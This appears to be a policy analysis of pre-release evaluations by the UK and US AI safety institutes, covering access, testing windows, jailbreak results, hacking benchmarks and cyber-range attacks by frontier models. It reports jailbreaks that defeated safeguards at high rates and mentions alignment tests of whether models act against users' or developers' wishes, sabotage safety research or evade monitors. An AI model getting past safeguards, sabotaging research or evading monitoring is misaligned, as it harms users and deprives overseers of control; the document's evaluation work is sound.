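In October 2024 the AI Security Institute listed what it needed for good evaluations. Besides technical discussions and the developer's own results, it wanted a helpful-only model alongside the version for release, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. It did not ask for the weights or for access to the model's internal activity. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, this is mostly black-box access, with fine-tuning as a grey-box addition.

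AISI also raised the idea of guarantees that developers would not log its tests, since logged prompts could end up in a later model's training data.

On timing, AISI asked for long enough to test the model, check the results and report to the developer before release. It was trying out three tiers of testing, in which worrying or surprising results at one tier would trigger the next:

- **Light:** automated tests across many subjects. The tests take a few days, and the whole process takes one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
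- **Standard:** partly manual tests, including new attacks on the safeguards, elicitation tailored to the model and some work by outside experts. These take one to two weeks.
- **Elevated:** deep tests with full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies. These take several weeks.

The light tier is the weak point, because if its automated tests miss a capability, nothing triggers the deeper tests that might find it. AISI acknowledged this problem and said it did not yet know how far results from one tier could stand in for results from the next. It described the tiers as a work in progress.

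Before the model arrives, AISI staff prepare the tests and a draft report, and agree on how to score the tasks and approach elicitation. This leaves the testing window for work that requires the model itself, such as settling the final prompts and tools, which depend on how the new model behaves.

AISI was also considering doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one for release. It is hard to know whether a proxy is similar enough, because the last stages of training can change both abilities and safeguards. AISI called the definition of similarity an open scientific question.

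### A worked schedule

The example below fits AISI's estimates into windows of 5, 10 and 20 working days. It assumes that "several weeks" means three weeks (15 working days), that AISI has enough staff, and that it has written its tests in advance.

If each tier starts only when the previous one has finished, and each takes the least time AISI estimates, the automated tests run from day 1 to day 5, the partly manual tests from day 6 to day 10, and the deep tests from day 11 to day 25. At the slower end of the estimates, the automated and partly manual tests alone take 20 days. If all the tiers start on day 1 and go at the fastest pace, the deep tests end on day 15.

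| Window | One tier after another | All tiers from day 1 | What testers could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 working days | Automated round, if it goes fast | Automated round and partly manual tests, if both go fast; a third of the deep tests | Whether the model beats earlier ones on prepared tests, and that any danger they confirm is real. A low score proves little. |
| 10 working days | Automated round, and partly manual tests if both go fast | Automated and partly manual tests, even if slow; two-thirds of the deep tests | Also whether a jump in scores survives closer inspection, and whether some tailored attacks defeat the safeguards. |
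| 20 working days | Automated and partly manual tests, even if slow; deep tests unfinished | All three tiers, with five days left to check and report | With all tiers finished, also how much help skilled people can get, and how well the safeguards resist weeks of expert attack. |

Only AISI's estimate for the automated round includes time for reporting. If partly manual tests ended on the last day of the window, the developer would have only raw results and no time to respond.

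Twenty days is slightly too short for the full sequence. Even if AISI started each tier as soon as the previous tests ended, without waiting for a report, it would need about 23 days: three for the automated tests, five for the partly manual ones and 15 for the deep ones.

Starting everything on day 1 would fit, but experts would have to begin before anyone knows what looks worrying. The tiers exist so that experts spend their time only on models that need it and concentrate on whatever looked worrying.

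Testing an earlier version of the model as a proxy could solve much of this timing problem. If AISI received that version 15 days before a 10-day window on the final model, it would have the 25 days that the fastest full sequence requires. It could repeat the automated tests on the final model in a few days to check that the two versions behave alike.

Charnock and colleagues are less optimistic about short windows, because they think testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. AISI's preparation partly addresses this concern, but not when a model has an ability that nobody had thought to test.

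### The windows that developers have disclosed

Few start dates have been published. Ministers rarely discuss individual tests, and the institutes' reports can be vague. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, for example, mentions only "a limited period" of access.

The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of which AISI received on Monday 22 September 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the model was released the following week, and Charnock and colleagues say AISI had less than a week to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged that AISI had sent its findings "on fairly short notice".

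The results were about as limited as the schedule suggests for five days. AISI called its work a "preliminary exploration" of whether the model might act against its users' or developer's wishes. It could compare the model with earlier ones, but warned that the absolute figures did not indicate how often the behaviour would occur in normal use. It had taken only initial steps to check its findings.

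Anthropic probably had a usable version for longer, since its staff worked with several early versions throughout the late stages of training. One of those might have served as a proxy for the final model. Anthropic later found no significant differences between the version AISI tested and the final model on the behaviours studied, which gives some support to testing earlier versions.

AISI got fairly deep access to GPT-6 Astra but too little time. It could read Astra's raw chain of thought, whereas the interface for ordinary users provides only summaries, and often failed to provide even those during AISI's tests. AISI completed four tests of how easily a monitor might follow Astra's reasoning, but it could not complete the agent tests, in which the model acts over many steps. The agent tests would have mattered most for a model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's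 system card, AISI said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors.

| Model and release | What is public about AISI's window |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, autumn 2025 | From 22 September; less than a week for evaluation |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI tested a version from before release; length unclear |
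| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI published findings six days after the announcement; start unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Reportedly none before release |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Some days or weeks before release; AISI called the time limited |

These cases may not be typical. A company that gave AISI a month might never have mentioned it, and some work on safeguards has involved longer collaboration and tools that customers don't get. But whenever AISI has commented on the time it had for these launches, it has described it as too short for a full evaluation.

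The wider evidence is similar. Charnock and colleagues found that some outside evaluators had no access before release, some had less than a week and some, according to the paper's summary, had more than 20 business days. The last figure is doubtful, because they write later in the paper that no company appears to have given evaluators more than 20 business days.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Sonnet 4.5 came out less than three months after the European Commission published the code, and AISI had about a quarter of the 20 days. The code does not necessarily entitle AISI to more time, because a developer could give the 20 days to a different evaluator.

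### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about the theft of their secrets. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. Testers who work with several companies may unintentionally carry useful knowledge from one to another. A helpful-only model is also a risk if the wrong people get it, since it would help with a real cyberattack as readily as with a test. Containment is another concern. After the accident it disclosed in August, AISI described changes to its evaluation security on 1 October 2026.

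Four weeks of outside testing may also delay a launch by four weeks, and companies watch each other closely. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI twice released competing models within two days of each other. Longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time, because staff have to supervise access and answer questions. The model may also change so much during a long testing window that the early results no longer apply.

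Fear of theft is a better reason to limit the depth of access than its length. Once a model is on sale, anyone can send it prompts for months, so a few more weeks of ordinary queries by a government institute add little risk. Competitive pressure over release timing is a better reason to keep access short, but it would be a weaker one if institutes could start testing early on a proxy model.

Charnock and colleagues argue that existing measures, such as confidentiality agreements and access through the developer's servers, can manage the security risks of grey-box access. They consider this level of access "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They add that one kind of access can partly make up for another. For example, a developer that can't give testers more time can share its own results so that testers can interpret their own sooner. The benefit is limited, because testers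 with a week may not be able to read a long file of internal reports.

### Matching access to risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) suggests deciding on each kind of access according to the risks it creates. The RUSI paper came out of three workshops in late 2025 and draws on the views of 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. The paper covers private companies and independent researchers who test models, not government regulators, but much of it would apply equally well to AISI.

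The central table in Hurel and colleagues' paper rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. Ordinary queries carry a high risk of jailbreaks and a medium risk of theft, since someone could train a copy on the model's answers. Viewing the model's internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the internals, including by fine-tuning, is the most dangerous overall because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

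In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Testers who work through the developer's servers can't leak the weights this way because they don't receive them.

The ratings are meant to help a developer choose precautions instead of refusing access. If testers need to fine-tune a model, the developer can confine that work to an isolated environment. If they need to see the weights, it can provide a secure facility where the weights can't be copied. Other precautions apply at every level, including vetting staff, giving testers no more access than the test requires, and making their accounts expire automatically.

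Hurel and colleagues also want developers and testers to agree on common names for levels of access, and they offer the three levels from Charnock and colleagues as a starting point. They propose shared rules for granting, monitoring and ending access, and regular revision of the risk ratings as evidence comes in. They do not define how much access is enough or how long a test should last. They treat time mainly as a security problem, since an intruder can use an account that stays open too long. A 20-day window is compatible with their framework, provided that access ends when the window does.

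Hurel and colleagues' proposals conflict with AISI's requirements on one point. To prevent theft, they recommend that someone log and review testers' sessions, and that developers check the prompts for suspicious patterns. AISI wants to keep its prompts out of developers' records so that its tests stay secret. A developer could perhaps record how heavily testers use a model without keeping the text, but that would make it harder to notice a tester, or someone with a stolen password, slowly copying the model.

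## What the joint British and American tests of 2024 found

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two unreleased models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and then published long reports on their methods, scores and mistakes. Newer models have long since surpassed both, but the reports remain useful because they show in detail what two governments did with early access.

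Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results four weeks later. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the institutes had never before shared results of parallel tests. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their results for it on 18 December. Both times, the institutes gave the developer their initial findings before release.

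Although the tests were called joint, each institute ran its own, and the two then helped each other improve the methods and interpret the findings. The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but they tested only Sonnet's safeguards.

### How the tests worked

In many of the tests, US AISI and UK AISI ran the model as an agent in a simple loop. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model replied, usually with some reasoning followed by a proposed action. The software turned the action into a command, ran it on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record. The loop continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. In the American hacking tests, the model could send up to 100 messages.

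The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a target system. Software could score these tasks by checking whether the model submitted the right text.

Before running the full test set, staff ran trials on a separate development set of tasks. They read the records, looked for faults in the prompts or tools that were holding the model back, and fixed them. They used separate tasks because tuning an agent on the test tasks would have inflated its scores. The separation wasn't perfect, because staff also fixed a few faults after seeing Sonnet's test results, and AISI's development tasks for software were variants of some of its test tasks.

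An attacker who can tell whether an attack has worked can keep trying until it does. The institutes therefore counted a hacking task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, a measure called Pass@10. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. If attempts are independent, a model with a Pass@1 of 10% on a task has a Pass@10 of about 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

### Sonnet's abilities

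AISI tested the new Sonnet on 47 hacking challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that AISI had developed privately. Experts rated their difficulty. The new Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 challenges at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security. The previous version solved 82% and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 52%. Fourteen challenges were at the level of an apprentice with one to three years' professional experience. The new Sonnet solved 36% of these, the previous version 29% and GPT-4o none.

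AISI staff then went back to three tasks and helped the model. In one, it found the devices on a network and made a correct plan, but could not carry it out even with guidance. In another, staff supplied the right method and part of the code, but the model still failed to write a working attack. These trials are more informative than the scores because they show how much of the work a human would still have to do.

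US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. Sonnet solved 32.5% of them, and the best comparison model solved 35%. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that the first successful human team took more than 75 minutes to solve.

US AISI tested AI development with nine tasks in which the model had to make a machine-learning program better or faster. A score of 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant matching the best human result. Sonnet averaged 57%. UK AISI tested software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning with 14 groups of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR's. Sonnet's clearest lead was in general reasoning, where it scored 47% and the best comparison model scored 35%. It never succeeded at removing duplicates from a large dataset, which takes an expert about six hours. Staff noticed that it tended to submit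 a plausible solution immediately, without first trying it on a small part of the data.

Only the American biology results are public. US AISI asked Sonnet 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills. Sonnet was about as good as PhD-level experts at reading tables, and worse at reading figures, correcting laboratory protocols and planning DNA cloning. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored well below the experts until staff gave it suitable software, and then slightly above them.

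UK AISI also tested biology but withheld its findings on Sonnet, and later those on o1, without giving a reason. The findings may have been too sensitive to publish. US AISI asked Sonnet about ordinary research and did not test what it knew about biological weapons.

### Sonnet's safeguards

The safeguard tests produced the clearest result in either report. AISI tested the new Sonnet with an unmodified jailbreak it had designed for the previous version. On harmful requests from a public set called HarmBench, the new model complied 78% of the time on a single attempt, and with 98% of the requests at least once in five attempts. The figures were 72% and 85% on AISI's private set of requests for help with crimes, on which the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had advised.

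A jailbreak can make a model less competent, so that it agrees to help but does so badly. To check for this, AISI applied the same jailbreak to harmless graduate-level science questions. The model's score fell only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

AISI used a different jailbreak on agents given tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. The jailbreak raised the share of tasks on which the model complied from 13% to 84%, though the agents used imitation tools that made the tasks easier than real crimes. The new model did resist one public attack better than the previous Sonnet. With 20 attempts per request, that attack worked on 19% of requests, down from 53%.

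US AISI tried four jailbreaks, including UK AISI's, and had another model grade the answers from 1 (useless) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1, but with any of the four, at least half scored 4 or 5. On a sample of 50 answers, the automated grader matched the staff's score on 32 and was within one point on 47, so the broad finding is more reliable than the precise averages.

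That grader was an unpublished helpful-only version of Sonnet, chosen because it would not refuse to grade harmful material. US AISI therefore had access to a model that customers could not use. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Stein-Perlman inferred that AISI had received less access for the June version. However, neither institute reported using the helpful-only version to measure hacking or biology capabilities.

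AISI concluded that Sonnet's safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* called the shortcomings alarming and cited them as proof of the American institute's importance. The finding was serious, but the institutes described the weakness as consistent with earlier research on other companies' models.

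### OpenAI's o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had more trouble testing o1. The early version they received often made mistakes when using tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted the prompts, added ways to recover from errors and ran the full set of tests again. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* found that o1 performed largely on a par with the comparison models, which now included the upgraded Sonnet, except in cryptography, where it did better. On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the challenges, while the best comparison models solved 35%. It solved everything any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three of the ten and the last in one.

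On AISI's own hacking tasks, o1 had no such lead. At the non-expert level, it solved 79% and the upgraded Sonnet solved 90%. The report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in the list of main findings but 36% in the detailed results, and the institutes used 36% in their short summary. Sonnet scored 46% at that level.

In software engineering, o1 scored 50% and Sonnet 67%. Part of the gap came from tasks that include some deliberately faulty tools, on which o1 scored 24% and Sonnet 72%. The early version of o1 had general trouble with tools, which may have contributed, although AISI did not make that connection.

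In biology, US AISI tested whether multiple-choice questions inflate a model's score by letting it rule out wrong answers. Staff rewrote 200 of the questions on DNA and protein sequences so that models had to produce the answer themselves, and scores generally fell. Some of the fall came from harsh marking, which, for example, counted 380 as wrong when the right answer was 379. On 33 questions about cloning, o1 matched human experts when staff took its most common answer from 20 attempts. US AISI said it remained uncertain what the results meant for real-world risk.

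| Test | Institute | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet (November report) | Best comparison | o1 (December report) | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking, Pass@10 | US AISI | 40 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Non-expert hacking, Pass@10 | AISI | 29 for Sonnet | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice hacking, Pass@10 | AISI | 14 for Sonnet, 13 for o1 | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
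| Improving machine-learning programs, average score | US AISI | 9 | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering, single attempt | AISI | Several groups | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning, single attempt | AISI | Several groups | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### Why small gaps mean little

Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 Cybench tasks, or 32.5%. For pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is approximately √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of tasks solved and N is the number of tasks. For Sonnet, this is √(0.325 × 0.675/40), or about 7 percentage points, which is roughly how much the score would vary if US AISI had drawn a different 40 tasks of the same kind. A common rough margin of two standard errors either way gives a range from about 18% to 47%.

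The best comparison model, at 35%, solved only one more task than Sonnet. AISI's apprentice results also differed by one task, since 36% and 29% of 14 tasks are five and four. NIST's summary of the tests compared Sonnet's 57% for improving machine-learning programs with 48% for the best comparison model, and included a general warning about margins of error. In the full report, US AISI said the difference was "no statistically significant improvement".

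o1's lead on Cybench is harder to dismiss. It solved 18 tasks, while the next best two models solved 14 each, with a reported standard error of about 8 points for each score. All three models attempted the same tasks, and o1 solved every task that either of the others solved. Comparing the results task by task gives the 10-point gap a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 11 if the models had attempted different tasks. That is fair evidence of a real lead, although it rests on four tasks. If two equally good models differed on four tasks, one of them would solve all four about one time in eight.

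Standard errors also don't account for changes to the test. The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet again in December as a comparison for o1. Its Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35% and its apprentice score from 36% to 46%, but its score for improving machine-learning programs fell from 57% to 49%. On that last test, the previous Sonnet dropped from 46% in November's detailed results to 30%, even though the institutes tested the same public model both times.

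Between the November and December reports, US AISI raised the limit on messages from 60 to 100, added a two-hour limit on running tools and increased the number of attempts from five to ten. The December report also describes nine tasks but gives scores for only eight. Those changes, together with chance, changed the old model's score by more than most of the differences between rival models' scores, so the November and December scores are not directly comparable. A government that wanted to know whether a new model was more dangerous than the last would have needed to test both under the same conditions, as the institutes did within each report.

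### What the institutes would not conclude

The institutes said their results did not show whether either model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested pre-release versions for a limited time, in a few narrow subjects, with methods that were still changing. The version of o1 they tested also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. They warned that users with more time would probably get better performance from the models, and that changes before release might alter the results.

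Both institutes also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person to do it, so the scores may understate what the models could do. AISI said it did not have enough time to find the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. Few of AISI's tasks went beyond apprentice level, and none represented the skills of a well-funded state.

The institutes were also careful about ranking models. Staff had tuned the agents for the Sonnet exercise mainly to suit Anthropic's models, so OpenAI's may have looked weaker than they were. Such tuning makes sense when testing whether a new model has become more dangerous, because it reduces the risk of underestimating it, but it is a poor basis for deciding which company's model is better.

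AISI also admitted faults in its own data. In the Sonnet software tests, it ran some tasks fewer times than planned and may have counted some technical breakdowns as failures by the model. These admissions make the reports more credible, but they also suggest that the work was rushed.

### What the developers published

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* mentions the joint testing twice but gives none of its results. Anthropic described its own tests for dangerous capabilities in a few paragraphs without scores. It reported that Sonnet had improved in every risk area but did not need the company's next level of safeguards. It published some refusal rates, including a fall from 96% to 89% in correct refusals of toxic requests, but no success rates for jailbreaks. The institutes therefore gave the public numbers on hacking and safeguards for Sonnet that Anthropic had not.

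OpenAI disclosed much more about its own tests than about the institutes'. In o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the institutes had evaluated a version of the model, but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". This may be partly because the institutes did not publish their results until 13 days later. But OpenAI already had their initial findings, and the card does include results from METR and Apollo Research.

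The missing results would have complicated OpenAI's account of o1's hacking ability. On OpenAI's professional-level challenges, o1 solved 13% and its predecessor, o1-preview, 16%. On Cybench, US AISI found that o1 did better, solving 45% to o1-preview's 35%. The two tests used different tasks, so their percentages can't be compared directly, and the gap in OpenAI's test was small. Still, an outside test had found an improvement in cryptography that OpenAI's system card did not report.

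OpenAI said o1 scored lower than o1-preview on hacking tests largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions. In the web version of o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) explained that it had run these tests on a near-final version of o1, and that later changes improved how the model followed instructions. It judged that the earlier results still applied. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI mostly had not tested the released model for the card, and that many of the scores were too low to be a serious measure of what o1 could do.

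METR's results show that this problem could also have affected the institutes. In METR's tests, an early o1 did worse with a basic agent than a public model did. After METR adapted the agent to o1, the model did better than the best public model had with the basic agent, and about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR still thought about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including mistakes in using the tools. The institutes had also adapted their agents, but only in simple ways, so their finding that o1 was largely on a par with older models may have understated o1's abilities.

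OpenAI's own biology testing went further than any the institutes published. OpenAI used versions without the final safety training and had 46 experts compare several models' answers with those of human specialists. It concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. US AISI's multiple-choice questions could not have supported that conclusion, and the public cannot tell whether AISI's withheld tests could have.

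### What early access added

Most of the published scores did not require early access. Cybench, LAB-Bench and the American machine-learning tasks were public, so anyone with the skill and money could have run them on release day. The institutes did something similar in December, when they tested the released Sonnet through a commercial cloud service. Their reports came out after the models did, so they gave the public no advance warning.

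Early access let the developers hear the initial findings before release. The most useful finding for Anthropic was probably that a jailbreak built for the old Sonnet still worked on the new one, because a company can try to fix a specific fault like that before attackers exploit it. The o1 findings gave OpenAI less to act on, since they mainly described what the model could do and included no tests of its safeguards.

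A model may have been trained on public challenges and their solutions, which would inflate its score. AISI's private tasks helped check for this. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private hacking tasks than on the public ones, which is consistent with such inflation, but AISI thought there were too few tasks to be sure. The private results still gave AISI some evidence that its broad conclusions did not depend on memorised answers.

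The institutes could also call on experts whom few private testers could reach. Specialists from the NSA and the US cyber defence agency read records of o1's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what o1 could do in real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The reports do not set out the cyber specialists' opinions. Like AISI's biology findings, these opinions may have been more useful to the two governments than the published scores, but outsiders cannot check.

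## What the reports of 2025 and 2026 found

The two institutes published no more long joint reports on American models like those of late 2024. The next joint evaluation of a named model with the American centre listed on AISI's blog is dated 23 July 2026 and covers Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that neither institute needed permission to test. In the meantime, AISI published short studies of single risks, contributed passages to developers' system cards, and combined two years of results in a report without naming the models.

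The published reports became narrower. The 2024 reports covered biology, hacking and software together, while most of AISI's 2026 studies of named models are about hacking and a few are about whether models misbehave. AISI still tests for biological dangers, but its blog has no post from 2025 or 2026 devoted to a named frontier model's biological abilities.

| Subject of the report | Published | Model's release | Did testing begin before release? |
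|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of three Claude models | 26 November 2025 | Opus 4.1, August 2025; Sonnet 4.5, September; Opus 4.5, November | Yes for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; unclear for Opus 4.1 |
| Pooled trends | 18 December 2025 | More than 30 systems, mostly from 2022 to October 2025 | For some, unnamed |
| Hacking by Claude Mythos Preview | 13 April 2026; newer version, 13 May | Announced 7 April, but not open to the public | Yes; start date unclear |
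| Hacking by GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | On or before 30 April | Unclear |
| Hacking by Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | By July 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, in OpenAI's system card | September 2026 | 3 September | Yes; start date unclear |
| Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra | 28 September 2026 | 3 September | Unclear |
| Hacking by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 December 2026 | 3 September; mid-November | GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 November; unclear for GPT-6 Astra |

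As in 2024, AISI published its own reports on publicly available models after their release, so any benefit of starting tests early went to the developers and the government.

In its alignment tests of November 2025, AISI examined whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a "pre-release snapshot" of Opus 4.5 pursue aims that their users or developer did not intend. The snapshot was a copy saved during development, so the finished model may behave differently. AISI kept revising its testing methods, and in April 2026 it published an update on testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and a separate study of how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour.

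### Two years of tests in one report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than anything else the institute published in 2025 and 2026. Staff usually ran each task ten times on each model and plotted the best score any model had reached by a given date.

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and two years later they completed about half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, the kind that normally requires more than ten years' experience. Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

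AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on chemistry and one on biology. Specialists, most of them with doctorates, scored 48% on chemistry and 38% on biology. The best models scored roughly 61% on biology, about 60% higher than the specialists in relative terms.

AISI also ran trials in which non-experts tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54%. Models were weaker at completing a whole job alone. They could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled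 to design one from start to finish.

The institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. Getting past one model's defences against biological misuse took 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours of expert work. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

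In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours experts need to jailbreak a system may soon be a poor measure of its safety.

It is hard to tell how much early access contributed to the Trends Report. AISI said it had access to some models before their public release or with different safeguards, but did not say which. The report's charts plot each model by its release date, so they would look much the same if testing had begun on that day. Some of the research did not need unreleased models. For example, a survey of 2,028 people in Britain found that a third had used AI for emotional support or company.

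Leaving out names made it easier for AISI to publish bad news about companies whose cooperation it needs. It also protected the worst performers, because customers could not learn which recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

### The hacking tests of spring 2026

AISI did name the models in its 2026 hacking reports. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests using capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack. Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges. No model had completed any of these before April 2025.

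The main range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

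These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

A month later AISI had a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, took these results as a sign that the model had gained abilities since its launch. The Cooling Tower result is good evidence of that, because no model had completed the range before. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones is weaker evidence, because two versions that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the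 time.

AISI published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, according to Digital Today. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already available to everyone. OpenAI had collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, so a government tester with advance access would have been one of many early users.

The Decoder counts 95 hacking challenges across four levels of difficulty. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* gives scores on the expert challenges of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That 2.8-point lead is too small to mean much, since Mythos Preview's own score had been 73% in the report two weeks earlier, a difference of 4.4 points. Yellow also reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a full attack, in two of ten attempts, while AISI gave the figure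 as three in May.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were close, however. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar results as a reason to doubt Anthropic's alarm. The results fit equally well with the conclusion that OpenAI should have been more alarmed. Either way, AISI's published figures gave the public a comparison that neither company had a strong reason to make.

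AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its experts took about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI made a fix, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking it.

### Zero Energy

Later in the year AISI moved to better-defended targets. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers Zero Energy, the hardest range it had built. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path that the designers had planted for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

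The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has separate sections for office work, management and research, each with its own system of accounts, and it encrypts or signs internal traffic. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models started on a computer connected to the network, with no accounts on it. Their goal was to recover the stored form of an administrator's password for the research section. AISI gave them no help beyond telling them the goal.

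According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
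| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost of using the model | $168 | $429 | – |

A small sample is enough when results are this lopsided, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed 12 times out of 12 less than 5% of the time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI also found that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the defended services, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

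The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One Windows password protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely partly on cloud services.

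The test was also set up with a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge. The test therefore doesn't show that either model could have broken in from outside. The rest of the result is more reliable, because the models still had to find their own way to the password, and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage but never succeeded.

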